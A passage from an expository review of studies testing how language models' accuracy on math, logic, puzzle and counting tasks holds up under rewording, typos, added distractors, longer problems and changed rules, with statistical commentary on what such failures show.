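The other 12 models may not be robust either, because each model's original score is based on only 100 questions, so the test could easily miss a true drop of three or four points. But the re-evaluation also makes the apparent agreement among the 21 models in the Apple study weaker evidence. They all answered the same 100 original questions, and if those were slightly easier than the new versions, every model's score would tend to fall. All 20 re-evaluated models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, so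 the results provide little evidence about the strongest systems.

Larger and newer models also lose accuracy when the numbers change, though it is unclear how much of the loss is real. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) tested a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, Gemma4 31B and GPT-OSS 120B in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*. Their software extracted the calculation behind each problem, substituted other small numbers and recomputed the answer. Accuracy fell by 12 to 26 points on GSM8K, but most scores stayed near or above 98% on MAWPS and MultiArith, which contain shorter and more regular problems.

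The GSM8K figures probably overstate the effect. Barker and colleagues started from problems that a model had already answered correctly, so a model that makes random errors on 5% of problems would appear to lose 5 points even if the new numbers made no difference. A language model also planned the edits, and any faulty problem that got past the checks would count as a failure by the model under test. The results on the simpler collections suggest that random errors and faulty edits matter little there, but both are more likely in longer problems. Still, random errors alone would have to be very frequent to explain a loss of 26 points.

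Random changes can also make a model look more reliable than it is. Mondorf and colleagues searched each template for the versions hardest for a given model. They changed one blank at a time and kept the changes that moved the model's internal activity furthest from its usual state when it solved that problem correctly. Across seven models, the largest being Qwen-2.5-72B, the search produced performance drops up to five times as large as random sampling did. As the estimated difficulty rose, Qwen-2.5-7B went from making minor arithmetic errors to producing solutions that were wrong throughout. A random sample is still the better guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use, but the search is more useful when even rare failures are unacceptable.

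### Irrelevant information

Mirzadeh and colleagues found their largest effect when they added a sentence that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer, like the remark about smaller shrimps. Performance fell by up to 65%, and showing the models several worked examples of the same question did not fix this. The researchers thought the training problems had probably contained only the information needed to solve them. If so, using every number in the question would have been a very successful shortcut during training.

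*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) supports this. It compared irrelevant clauses that seemed to call for a calculation with purely descriptive clauses that contained the same numbers. The descriptive clauses reduced accuracy about half as much as the calculation clauses when models used a chain of thought, and about two thirds as much when they didn't. Descriptive clauses with no digits had no detectable effect. Extra text by itself therefore does little harm, and the models seem to go wrong by trying to use the irrelevant numbers.

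However, some irrelevant sentences are ambiguous. If a problem about selling fruit mentions that five apples are bruised, a reader might reasonably leave those five out of the sale. People generally expect the details in a school problem to matter, and a model that subtracts the five may be calculating correctly from an interpretation the author didn't intend.

Reasoning models released after the Apple study seem to cope better with altered problems. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) made 4,473 altered versions of the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic, with up to five levels of severity for each kind of change. Golsefid tested OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Phi4-mini, a small open model. A model counted as having collapsed once its accuracy fell below 80% of its score on the unaltered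 questions. GPT-4o-mini collapsed when non-essential material surrounded the question, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. The stronger models also handled paraphrases, changes of format and noisy text well.

These results aren't directly comparable with the 65% figure, because Golsefid used different distracting sentences and a model can lose almost a fifth of its accuracy without collapsing. But they suggest that the severe losses reported in 2024 are not typical of later reasoning models.

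All four models' performance dropped sharply when Golsefid added conflicting instructions, such as a command to ignore part of the problem. This is weak evidence about their arithmetic, since the models also had to decide which instruction to follow. They also did badly on questions with an impossible premise, calculating an answer instead of pointing out that none existed.

### Alice's brother

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a very short question, called the Alice in Wonderland problem, to avoid large numbers and distracting details. Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. If she has *M* sisters, the answer is *M* + 1.

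The researchers wrote four versions of the question, with no number above seven, and gave each model at least 30 attempts at every version with each type of prompt. GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. The other models without special training in reasoning scored below 40% in the main comparison, and some never answered correctly.

The averages hide large differences between versions. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. Chance can't explain this, because a score based on 60 attempts has a standard error of at most 6.5 percentage points.

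Three control questions about the same family tested whether the models lacked some basic skill:

| Question | Answer, if Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters |
|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | *N* |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | *N* + *M* |
| How many girls are there in total? | *M* + 1 |

Models that scored close to zero on some versions of the original question did well on all three controls, with little variation between versions. The third control is the most informative because it has the same answer as the original and also requires counting Alice as one of the girls. So the models could read the numbers, follow the family relations and do the addition, but they failed when they had to answer from the brother's point of view. Like the small networks trained on DataAlchemy, they did not reliably combine abilities they showed separately.

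Nezhurina and colleagues tested reasoning models on a related problem about Alice's male and female friends. To prevent ambiguity, they specified that everyone mentioned was friends with everyone else and had no other friends. The table compares the models' average accuracy on this problem with their scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students.

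| Model | AIME 2024 | Alice's friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 70B | 70.0% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 0.3% |

Reasoning training clearly helped. Averaged over the friends problem and two harder ones, the largest conventional models stayed well below 20%, while most reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters scored between 30% and 60%. But most of the reasoning models still did much better on some versions of a problem than on others. The exceptions were OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini, which scored above 70% and varied little. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so these results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

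The study also gives the clearest example of how contamination can mislead. The researchers published the original question in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, answered nearly every version correctly, even with Alice renamed Bob. On a new problem that mentioned both Alice and Bob, its accuracy collapsed. To test whether exposure to the question could produce this pattern, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly 100% on most versions, but it still did badly on the new problem.

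Contamination could therefore explain Claude's result, though only Anthropic could check whether it did. It could also explain the good scores of o1-preview and o3-mini. Another weakness, which Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge, is that they tested only a few variations. They measured each model's accuracy on these very precisely, but we can't estimate from so few sentences how common such failures are.

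### Spelling and formatting

Strong models still lose accuracy when the text contains mistakes. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied many small changes to existing benchmarks. The table shows the average number of percentage points models lost on six multiple-choice benchmarks under the most harmful change in each category.

| Model | Spelling, spacing and other word-level changes | Symbols or blank space around the prompt | Added persona, emotion or explanation | Paraphrase |
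|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Symbols around the prompt did far less harm to the two commercial models than to Llama 3.1 8B, but word-level changes lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points. Each figure comes from the most harmful of several changes, so chance accounts for some of it. A chain of thought made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate overall but hardly more robust. On the three most damaging word-level changes, it reduced the average loss only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

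Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the form of the prompt. Let *pᵢ* be the share of versions of question *i* that the model gets right, and let *Y* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

Var(*Y*) = Var(*pᵢ*) + average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*).

The first term measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, and the second measures how often different versions of the same question get different results. They define brittleness as the second term's share of the total, which was around half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones.

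These proportions don't measure how often a model fails. A model that fails 5% of the versions of every question has the same 95% accuracy as one that always fails the same 5% of questions, but the first has a brittleness score of 100% and the second a score of zero. The researchers also ran each version only once, so their method counts any randomness in the model's answers as an effect of the wording. They therefore treat the prompt's share as an upper limit.

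Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, looked at typing errors in more detail. They altered one word in ten, either by replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent letters. Their four benchmarks covered reading comprehension, everyday physical knowledge, continuing short passages, and arithmetic (GSM8K).

| Model | Clean text | Wrong key | Swapped letters |
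|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Larger models handle some of these errors better. On GSM8K, swapped letters lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's score by 13 points, compared with 28 for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 points from wrong keys with extended reasoning off and 14.7 with it on. Inserting fillers such as "um" made almost no difference to the open models' scores.

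Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to the way models split text into tokens. A familiar word may be a single token, while a misspelling of it breaks into several unusual ones. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B solved 64.2% of problems misspelt with wrong keys and 66.2% of problems padded to the same length. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In their more convincing analysis of 4,160 altered problems, a correct answer was more likely to become wrong the more a misspelling had broken up the words, even after they allowed for length.

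Damaging a question can also remove information. Readers can't reliably correct a wrong digit the way most can correct "expkains". Zhu and colleagues found that numeric tokens accounted for most of the failures on GSM8K. This may partly explain why their results look worse than those of Golsefid, who found stronger models robust to noisy text but only accepted altered questions whose numbers were intact.

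Typing errors therefore still cause mistakes in stronger models, so we shouldn't assume that a benchmark score will hold for carelessly typed questions. But these mistakes are poor evidence for premise 3, because a model that misreads a question may be applying a general method to the problem as it read it, rather than relying on a keyword or other surface correlation.

### Labelling correct answers "robust" or "spurious"

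More recent tests apply the same approach to olympiad mathematics. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) set up a competition to predict whether a model that solved a problem will still solve it when it is rewritten, using the model's internal activity. GPT-5.2 solved one triangle problem every time in its original wording and 60% of the time after a paraphrase. On a different problem, typing errors reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 60% to 30%. The organisers picked these cases to show that their rewrites can mislead strong models, so they don't measure how often this happens.

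Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, entered the competition and analysed its labels. A problem qualifies if the model always solves the original. The organisers then try up to seven kinds of rewriting and find the largest drop,

Δ = max (*a*₀ − *aᵣ*),

where *a*₀ is the model's accuracy on the original and *aᵣ* its accuracy after rewriting *r*. They call the answer "robust" if Δ is at most 0.10 and "spurious" if it is at least 0.25. Cases in between get no label. The models were GPT-OSS-120B and four small reasoning models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters.

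Taking the largest of several drops makes the label sensitive to chance. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving any version of a problem, and the organisers test each of seven rewrites ten times. The model has about a 40% chance of getting seven or fewer correct answers on at least one rewrite, which leads to the label "spurious", and only about a 12% chance of the label "robust". Štefánik and colleagues plan to leave out cases where the drop is not consistent, which should reduce the effect of chance, and more attempts per rewrite would reduce it further.

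The choice of rewrites matters even more. Six of the seven kinds of rewrite preserve the answer, but the seventh adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the correct response is that there is no solution. In a sample of olympiad problems, Ishraq and colleagues found that the contradiction determined 43% of the labels, while surface changes such as renaming or typing errors each determined 10% or less. These percentages are rough because only seven problems qualified for the analysis.

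In a separate test with contradictory premises, one of the small models, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, never flagged the contradiction in 274 attempts, and in 44% of them it gave the answer to the original problem. This is a serious fault, but it isn't brittleness, because the contradiction changes the problem's logic. A model might solve the original by a general method and still fail to check whether the altered problem makes sense, so the label "spurious" is misleading in many of these cases.

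On easier competition problems from the MATH benchmark, moving a problem to a different setting also lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B by at least 25 points in 86% of cases. If the rewrites kept the difficulty the same, the model is very brittle to surface changes, though it has only 8 billion parameters.

### Changing the rules

Another group of tests changes the rules. In ordinary arithmetic, 36 + 25 = 61. In base 9, where you carry at nine instead of ten, 36 + 25 = 62. The method of addition is the same, so someone who understands it should be able to adapt, but reciting sums remembered from ordinary arithmetic now gives the wrong answer.

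In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other commercial models familiar tasks alongside versions with changed assumptions, such as spatial problems with rotated directions. They also checked separately whether the models understood the new assumptions. GPT-4 usually passed this check but still did substantially worse on the changed tasks, with or without a chain of thought. In most cases the models did better than chance on these tasks, which suggests that they had some general ability beyond what they had memorised.

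The comprehension check rules out the possibility that the model misunderstood the instructions, but it doesn't make the two tasks equally hard. Most people who understand base 9 would still add more slowly and make more mistakes in it than in base 10, because they would have to keep suppressing a habit. The same objection applies to the problems in which Chen and colleagues put addition before multiplication. A drop in accuracy on such a task shows that the model's success depends partly on practice with the usual rule. It would show that the model has no general method only if accuracy fell to chance, and GPT-4 did better than chance.

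Recent reasoning models can follow unfamiliar formal rules far more accurately than ordinary models, but such rules may still cause them difficulty. *PrologMCP* (2026) tested OpenAI and Claude models on logic problems, including some from PARARULE-Plus, a collection that treats negation in a non-standard way. In the programming language Prolog, for example, "not P" counts as true whenever the program fails to prove P, whereas in everyday reasoning a lack of proof leaves the matter open. Ordinary models became less accurate as problems required more inference steps, while models with reasoning switched on remained accurate. *PrologMCP* nevertheless suggests that the unusual negation may challenge even strong reasoning models, because they must suppress the more familiar meaning of "not".

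Invented rules can also support the defenders' case, provided that the model could not have learned the answers in training. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) gave models rules for made-up languages derived from English, including one for word order. The researchers searched eight popular training corpora and Google for key phrases from the prompts and answers. They also tested whether short word sequences in the corpora could predict the correct answers. They conclude from these checks and the design of the rules that direct memorisation cannot explain the models' successes. Commercial training data may include material outside those eight corpora, but an invented rule that conflicts with ordinary English leaves much less for a model to recite than a published word problem does.

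## Accuracy on longer and more complex problems

A test can also keep a problem's rules but make the problem longer, so that the solver has to apply the same rules more times. This is a distribution shift if the training data contains mostly shorter examples, and the small networks that Yang and colleagues trained from scratch did badly on problems longer than those in their training data. But a longer problem also gives the solver more chances to make a mistake, so a fall in accuracy isn't evidence of brittleness until we have accounted for those extra chances.

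### How small errors add up

In the Tower of Hanoi, *n* disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, you move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the *n* − 1 on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

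M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1,

so each extra disk roughly doubles the work. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the solution, it will solve a puzzle of *T* moves with probability *p*ᵀ.

| Disks | Moves | Solved at 99% accuracy per move | Solved at 99.9% | Solved at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
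| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01% | 2% | 66% |

A model with 99.9% accuracy per move would solve nearly every five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle but almost no twelve-disk puzzles, even though its accuracy per move is the same for both.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same calculation to show that a model with accuracy *p* on each step can complete a task of ln *s* / ln *p* steps with success rate *s*. For a 50% success rate, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. An improvement that barely changes a model's score on a benchmark of short problems can therefore let it complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

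The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects itself. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that models' accuracy per step varies over a long task and that they may correct some mistakes. The formula is still a useful baseline. Whatever the value of *p*, the number of steps must grow about sevenfold for success to fall from 80% to 20% (ln 0.2 / ln 0.8 ≈ 7.2). In the Tower of Hanoi, that takes slightly less than three extra disks, so a constant error rate would look like a sudden collapse on a graph of accuracy against the number of disks. If accuracy falls much faster than this, a constant error rate can't fully explain it.

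### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Farajtabar and colleagues used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules:

- **Checker Jumping:** *n* red and *n* blue checkers face each other across one empty space and have to swap sides. A checker can only move forward, either by sliding into the space or by jumping over one checker of the other colour. The shortest solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
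- **River Crossing:** *n* actors and their *n* agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there.
- **Blocks World:** the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

The researchers mainly compared reasoning models with similar models that did not reason at length: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also tested o3-mini and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They ran each puzzle size 25 times and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. They checked every move with a simulator and counted an attempt as a failure if it contained an illegal move.

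"The Illusion of Thinking" found that on small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles both kinds scored zero, however many tokens they used. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and none with nine.

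The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near the point where their accuracy collapsed they wrote shorter ones, even though most were far below their token limits. The shortening was clearest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early in its chain of thought and then went on to wrong ones. It found the correct solution late on medium-sized puzzles and never found one on the largest.

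In another experiment, the researchers put a solution algorithm in the prompt. They expected this to help, because following a procedure should take less computation than finding one, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same point. This is good evidence that the models executed the algorithm unreliably in the Tower of Hanoi, where it determines every move. The evidence is weaker in Checker Jumping, because the supplied algorithm was a general search that tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so a model following it would still have had to find the solution.

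Compounding errors explain only part of the collapse. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50, which suggests an error rate of 2% to 2.5% per move. At that rate, Claude would have solved only about half of the five-disk puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them. Claude also got past 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, even though those early moves were no harder, because the shortest twelve-disk solution begins with the entire shortest ten-disk solution. The models seem to have made more errors per move when the puzzle was larger.

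Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in a River Crossing puzzle with an 11-move solution. Farajtabar and colleagues offered a different explanation for this gap. They suggested that the web contains few examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs, so the models had rarely been trained on them. This would fit premise 2 of the critics' argument, but nobody outside the companies could check the training data.

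### Output limits, impossible puzzles and written-out moves

The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), is a short comment written largely by Claude Opus. Lawsen first objects that the models may have run out of tokens. He estimates that each move takes 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens would allow solutions for 12 or 13 disks. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit. He argues instead that the models cut their answers short, as when one wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

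Farajtabar and colleagues reply that the models usually went wrong early. Cutting an answer short would leave the list of moves incomplete, but it wouldn't put an illegal move near the beginning. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time continuing from the position it had reached. Its success rate still dropped sharply at around eight disks, so the need to write one long answer doesn't fully explain the failures. When two copies of the model worked together, they struggled from four disks onwards, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rules.

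A related objection is that models pick each token partly at random, which makes a mistake more likely in a long answer. The Apple researchers switched this randomness off in DeepSeek-R1, and the model's accuracy collapsed slightly earlier. That rules out random sampling as the main cause, but a model that always picks its most probable token can still make mistakes, and more moves give it more chances to make one.

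Lawsen rightly objected that the original River Crossing experiment included impossible puzzles, which had six or more pairs and a boat for three people. With a boat for *k* people, a solution exists only if *k* is at least 4 or the number of pairs is at most 2*k* − 1. The revised Apple paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs and points out that most models had already failed with three pairs.

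Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable puzzles and found that puzzle size was not the main difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which took up to 200 correct moves. It did worst with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of crossings work. With a larger boat, the solver can repeat a simple pattern as often as needed.

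Finally, Lawsen objects to making models write out every move. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. The Apple researchers answer that such programs are probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding the puzzle. They compare accepting a program to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand.

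The model can state the general rule when it writes a correct program, though this rule is in many textbooks. Its wrong moves show that it doesn't apply the rule reliably, even when the rule is in the prompt. This unreliability matters to anyone who relies on the model. Whether it also shows a lack of ability is a separate question about competence and performance. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory published similar results, told Quanta Magazine that we want an AI system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not we call that reasoning.

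The Tower of Hanoi result therefore still holds for the models of early 2025, including their failure to benefit from being given the algorithm. So does the fall in reasoning effort, which Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also observed in Gemini. We can learn nothing about the models from the impossible River Crossing puzzles. The suggestion of a "fundamental" barrier goes beyond the evidence, because tests of a few models on four puzzles can't show what other models or training methods could do.

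### Later models

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) studied where the errors occur. They gave o4-mini, GPT-5.2 and two open reasoning models the optimal strategy for each puzzle. In one experiment, they requested each move separately and included only the current position, so earlier text could not confuse the model. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move. In Checker Jumping, most moves had an error rate near zero, but a few had rates above 50% for o4-mini with twelve or more checkers a side and for GPT-5.2 with fifteen.

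Taking the majority answer from repeated attempts corrects only some errors. If a model gets a move wrong 8% of the time, the majority of eleven independent attempts will be wrong less than 0.01% of the time. But if it makes the same mistake 60% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 75% of the time. A single move of the second kind can keep a model from solving a puzzle even if it makes almost every other move correctly, so a collapse in whole-puzzle accuracy may reflect errors at only a few positions.

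The difficult positions also differed from model to model, which suggests that they weren't inherently hard. Pushkin and Abbé got past many of them by having the model predict eight moves ahead from neighbouring positions and combining the predictions. With this method, o4-mini solved Checker Jumping with 13 checkers a side in 76% of runs, and GPT-5.2 solved the 323-move version with 17 a side in 80%. Both models ran at low reasoning effort, so the results probably understate what they can do.

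In a broader re-test, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy collapsed in newer systems too. It tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a threshold that depended on the task. Longer chains of thought did not reliably help, and gains on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others.

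Utsho and colleagues conclude that the models rely on brittle heuristics because, they argue, genuine algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually. But under the formula *p*ᵀ, which they also give, a model that follows the right algorithm with a small error rate would fail abruptly as the number of disks rises. They define the threshold as the point where accuracy falls fastest, and any declining curve has such a point. Their results support premise 2 for these puzzles, but the shape of the decline can't establish premise 3 unless it is compared with the decline expected from *p*ᵀ.

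Sébastien Bubeck says GPT-5.5 and later models are free of the problem, but none of these re-tests included them. Quanta Magazine gives no test results to support his claim, and Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit the Apple results. The claim is plausible given the long proofs that recent models have produced, but a proof doesn't require hundreds of nearly identical steps. Subbarao Kambhampati agrees that newer models have extended what he calls the "inference horizon", the limit of a model's training and ability to follow steps. He thinks they have probably done so through more examples and better reward signals, in most cases without learning the underlying algorithm.

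### Counting identical symbols

Counting needs no strategy, so it isolates the effect of length better than tasks that do. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) tested 126 model variants by asking how many letters were in sequences such as "a, a, a, a". Every model stopped counting correctly on sequences far shorter than the longest text it could accept.

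To find out why, Dai and Fan examined Gemma 3 27B, which made its first mistake at 27 items and then gave answers such as 60 and 100 for a wide range of lengths. While the model counted correctly, a linear measurement of its internal activity rose with the true count. This pattern disappeared when the answers went wrong. They concluded that the models have a limited number of count-like internal states, "analogous to counting on fingers", and start guessing once they run out.

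Later in 2026, Dai and Fan extended the study to 205 models in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* and revised this explanation. They define a model's counting capacity as the length beyond which it no longer gives the exact answer most of the time. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Across models released in different years, the median capacity rose 1.6-fold while the amount of text the models could accept grew about 80-fold.

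Compounding errors can't explain these failures. Accuracy typically dropped from above 80% to below 20% over a range of lengths equal to about a tenth of the model's capacity. If the error rate per item were constant, the length would have to grow sevenfold to produce the same drop. Many wrong answers were also systematic, with some off by exactly 100 and others round numbers unrelated to the true count.

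The revised study examined the internal activity of six open models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters. Once the count exceeded a model's capacity, the signal in the early layers still rose with the true count, though more slowly than before, while the signal in the last layer fell. The researchers could no longer read the exact count at any point they measured. But some information about the count survives without reaching the answer, so the models don't simply run out of states.

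Extended reasoning did not change the median capacity across 77 models tested with and without it, although it typically used 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan attribute this to the items being identical. A model can write "37 so far", but nothing in the sequence marks where the 37th item is. Their explanation fits a second test, in which models tracked objects as they swapped places. Each step in that test names the objects involved, and reasoning improved performance in 12 of 13 models, typically by a factor of 4.6.

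Changing the symbols also affected how high the models could count. One leading model counted letters up to 89 when commas separated them, but only up to 19 with section signs (§). A procedure that met Nicholas Shea's standard would run the same way whatever the content, so it should not be this sensitive to punctuation. However, when the researchers tested 16 models with 11 sets of symbols, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in counting capacity, and the choice of symbols for only 6%. Each model seems to have its own limit, which the symbols can shift.

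This is the clearest evidence for premise 2 in models from 2026, but it provides little evidence about premise 3, because the task has no obvious keyword or other surface correlation to exploit. The task is also artificial, and the models could not use a program to count, which they could do in ordinary use. Dai and Fan screened 66 benchmarks and found that counting capacity correlates with the length of software tasks that models complete in tests by the evaluation group METR, even after allowing for general capability. The correlation rests on only 24 models, and Dai and Fan stress that they haven't shown counting to be necessary or sufficient for long tasks.

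### The structure of logic problems

The River Crossing results showed that the number of steps is only one source of difficulty. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) separated length from structure using 2-SAT logic problems. Each problem is a list of clauses such as "either Ana is on the Blue team or Ben is on the Red team". The solver must decide whether all the clauses can be true together and, if so, give an assignment that makes them true.

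A clause "*a* or *b*" means that if *a* is false then *b* must be true, and if *b* is false then *a* must be true. The solver can therefore follow chains of implications from one clause to the next. The list is contradictory exactly when, for some statement *x*, one chain leads from *x* to "not *x*" and another leads from "not *x*" back to *x*. A standard program can check this in time proportional to the length of the list. Es-sebbani and colleagues chose 2-SAT so that nobody could blame a model's failure on the problem being hard for any computer.

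The tests covered seven open models with 14 to 120 billion parameters, using ten formulas of each kind in six wordings. On contradictory lists, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 93.3% with 20 clauses to 40.0% with 100, and Qwen3-Next-80B's fell from 96.7% to 76.7%. But among lists of 50 clauses, accuracy also depended heavily on how the clauses were connected.

| Structure, with 50 clauses | GPT-OSS-120B: correct yes or no | GPT-OSS-120B: valid assignment | Qwen3-Next-80B: correct yes or no | Qwen3-Next-80B: valid assignment |
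|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cycle of implications that ends in contradiction | 56.7% | none exists | 81.7% | none exists |
| Many variables tied to a few free ones | 100% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 8.3% |
| Some variables forced to one value | 100% | 98.3% | 100% | 76.7% |
| Two groups of clauses joined by one link | 100% | 83.3% | 100% | 61.7% |

A correct answer can be weak evidence of reasoning, as the second row shows. Both models almost always said, correctly, that a solution existed, but they could rarely produce one. A model could earn the same score by habitually answering "yes", and Llama 3.3 70B did answer "yes" to 88.3% of the contradictory lists. Some of the failures reflect output limits instead, because the researchers counted unfinished answers as wrong and Phi-4-reasoning-plus often ran out of tokens.

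The study also tested changes that left the logic intact. Switching between fixed sentence patterns, such as ones about teams, doors or party guests, made little difference to accuracy, which is evidence against a simple dependence on keywords. Shuffling the clauses affected accuracy, and it helped in problems with many tied variables. Turning each clause into a short story lowered accuracy by about 25 points, but it also made the clauses harder to extract, as it would for a person. When half of a 100-clause list repeated the other half with new names, the problem was about as hard for the models as one with 100 different clauses, and their chains of thought seldom mentioned the repetition.

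*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) tested commercial models on 2-SAT problems, pairing each solvable formula with an unsolvable one so that a model that always answered "yes" would score only 50%. Claude Opus 4 recognised almost none of the larger unsolvable formulas, and DeepSeek's reasoning model became unstable at 25 variables. GPT-5 remained accurate on formulas with up to 50 variables, so not all reasoning models break down at these sizes.

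## Whether a failure shows that the ability is missing

Critics who cite brittleness usually conclude that the models lack some ability. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this inference the "robustness strategy". Their example is a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on tests from other instructors. The tutor had concluded that the student understood arithmetic. Now it seems more likely that the student cheated, or memorised the answers to questions that the tutor reused. For a language model, the inference runs:

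1. A model that has an ability should do well on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails a task of this type.
3. So the ability is no longer the best explanation of the model's successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

This is an inference to the best explanation, so it lowers our confidence without proving anything. How far it should fall depends on how often a system with the ability would fail the task anyway. By Bayes' rule,

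odds after the failure = odds before × P(failure | ability) / P(failure | no ability).

Suppose the tutor was 80% confident that the student understood arithmetic, which is odds of 4 to 1. A student who understands arithmetic might score at chance on another instructor's test 1% of the time, while one who had memorised the tutor's questions might do so 80% of the time. If the student scores at chance, the odds fall to 4 × 0.01 / 0.80 = 0.05, so the tutor should be only about 5% confident. But if the failure is nearly as likely with the ability as without it, say 60% against 90%, confidence falls only to 73%. Further failures with the same cause add little evidence.

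The difficulty is usually in step 2, because few tasks depend on only one ability. A written arithmetic test, for example, also requires the student to read the questions. Grzankowski and colleagues agree that the robustness strategy can reveal a missing ability, but they think an isolated failure rarely does.

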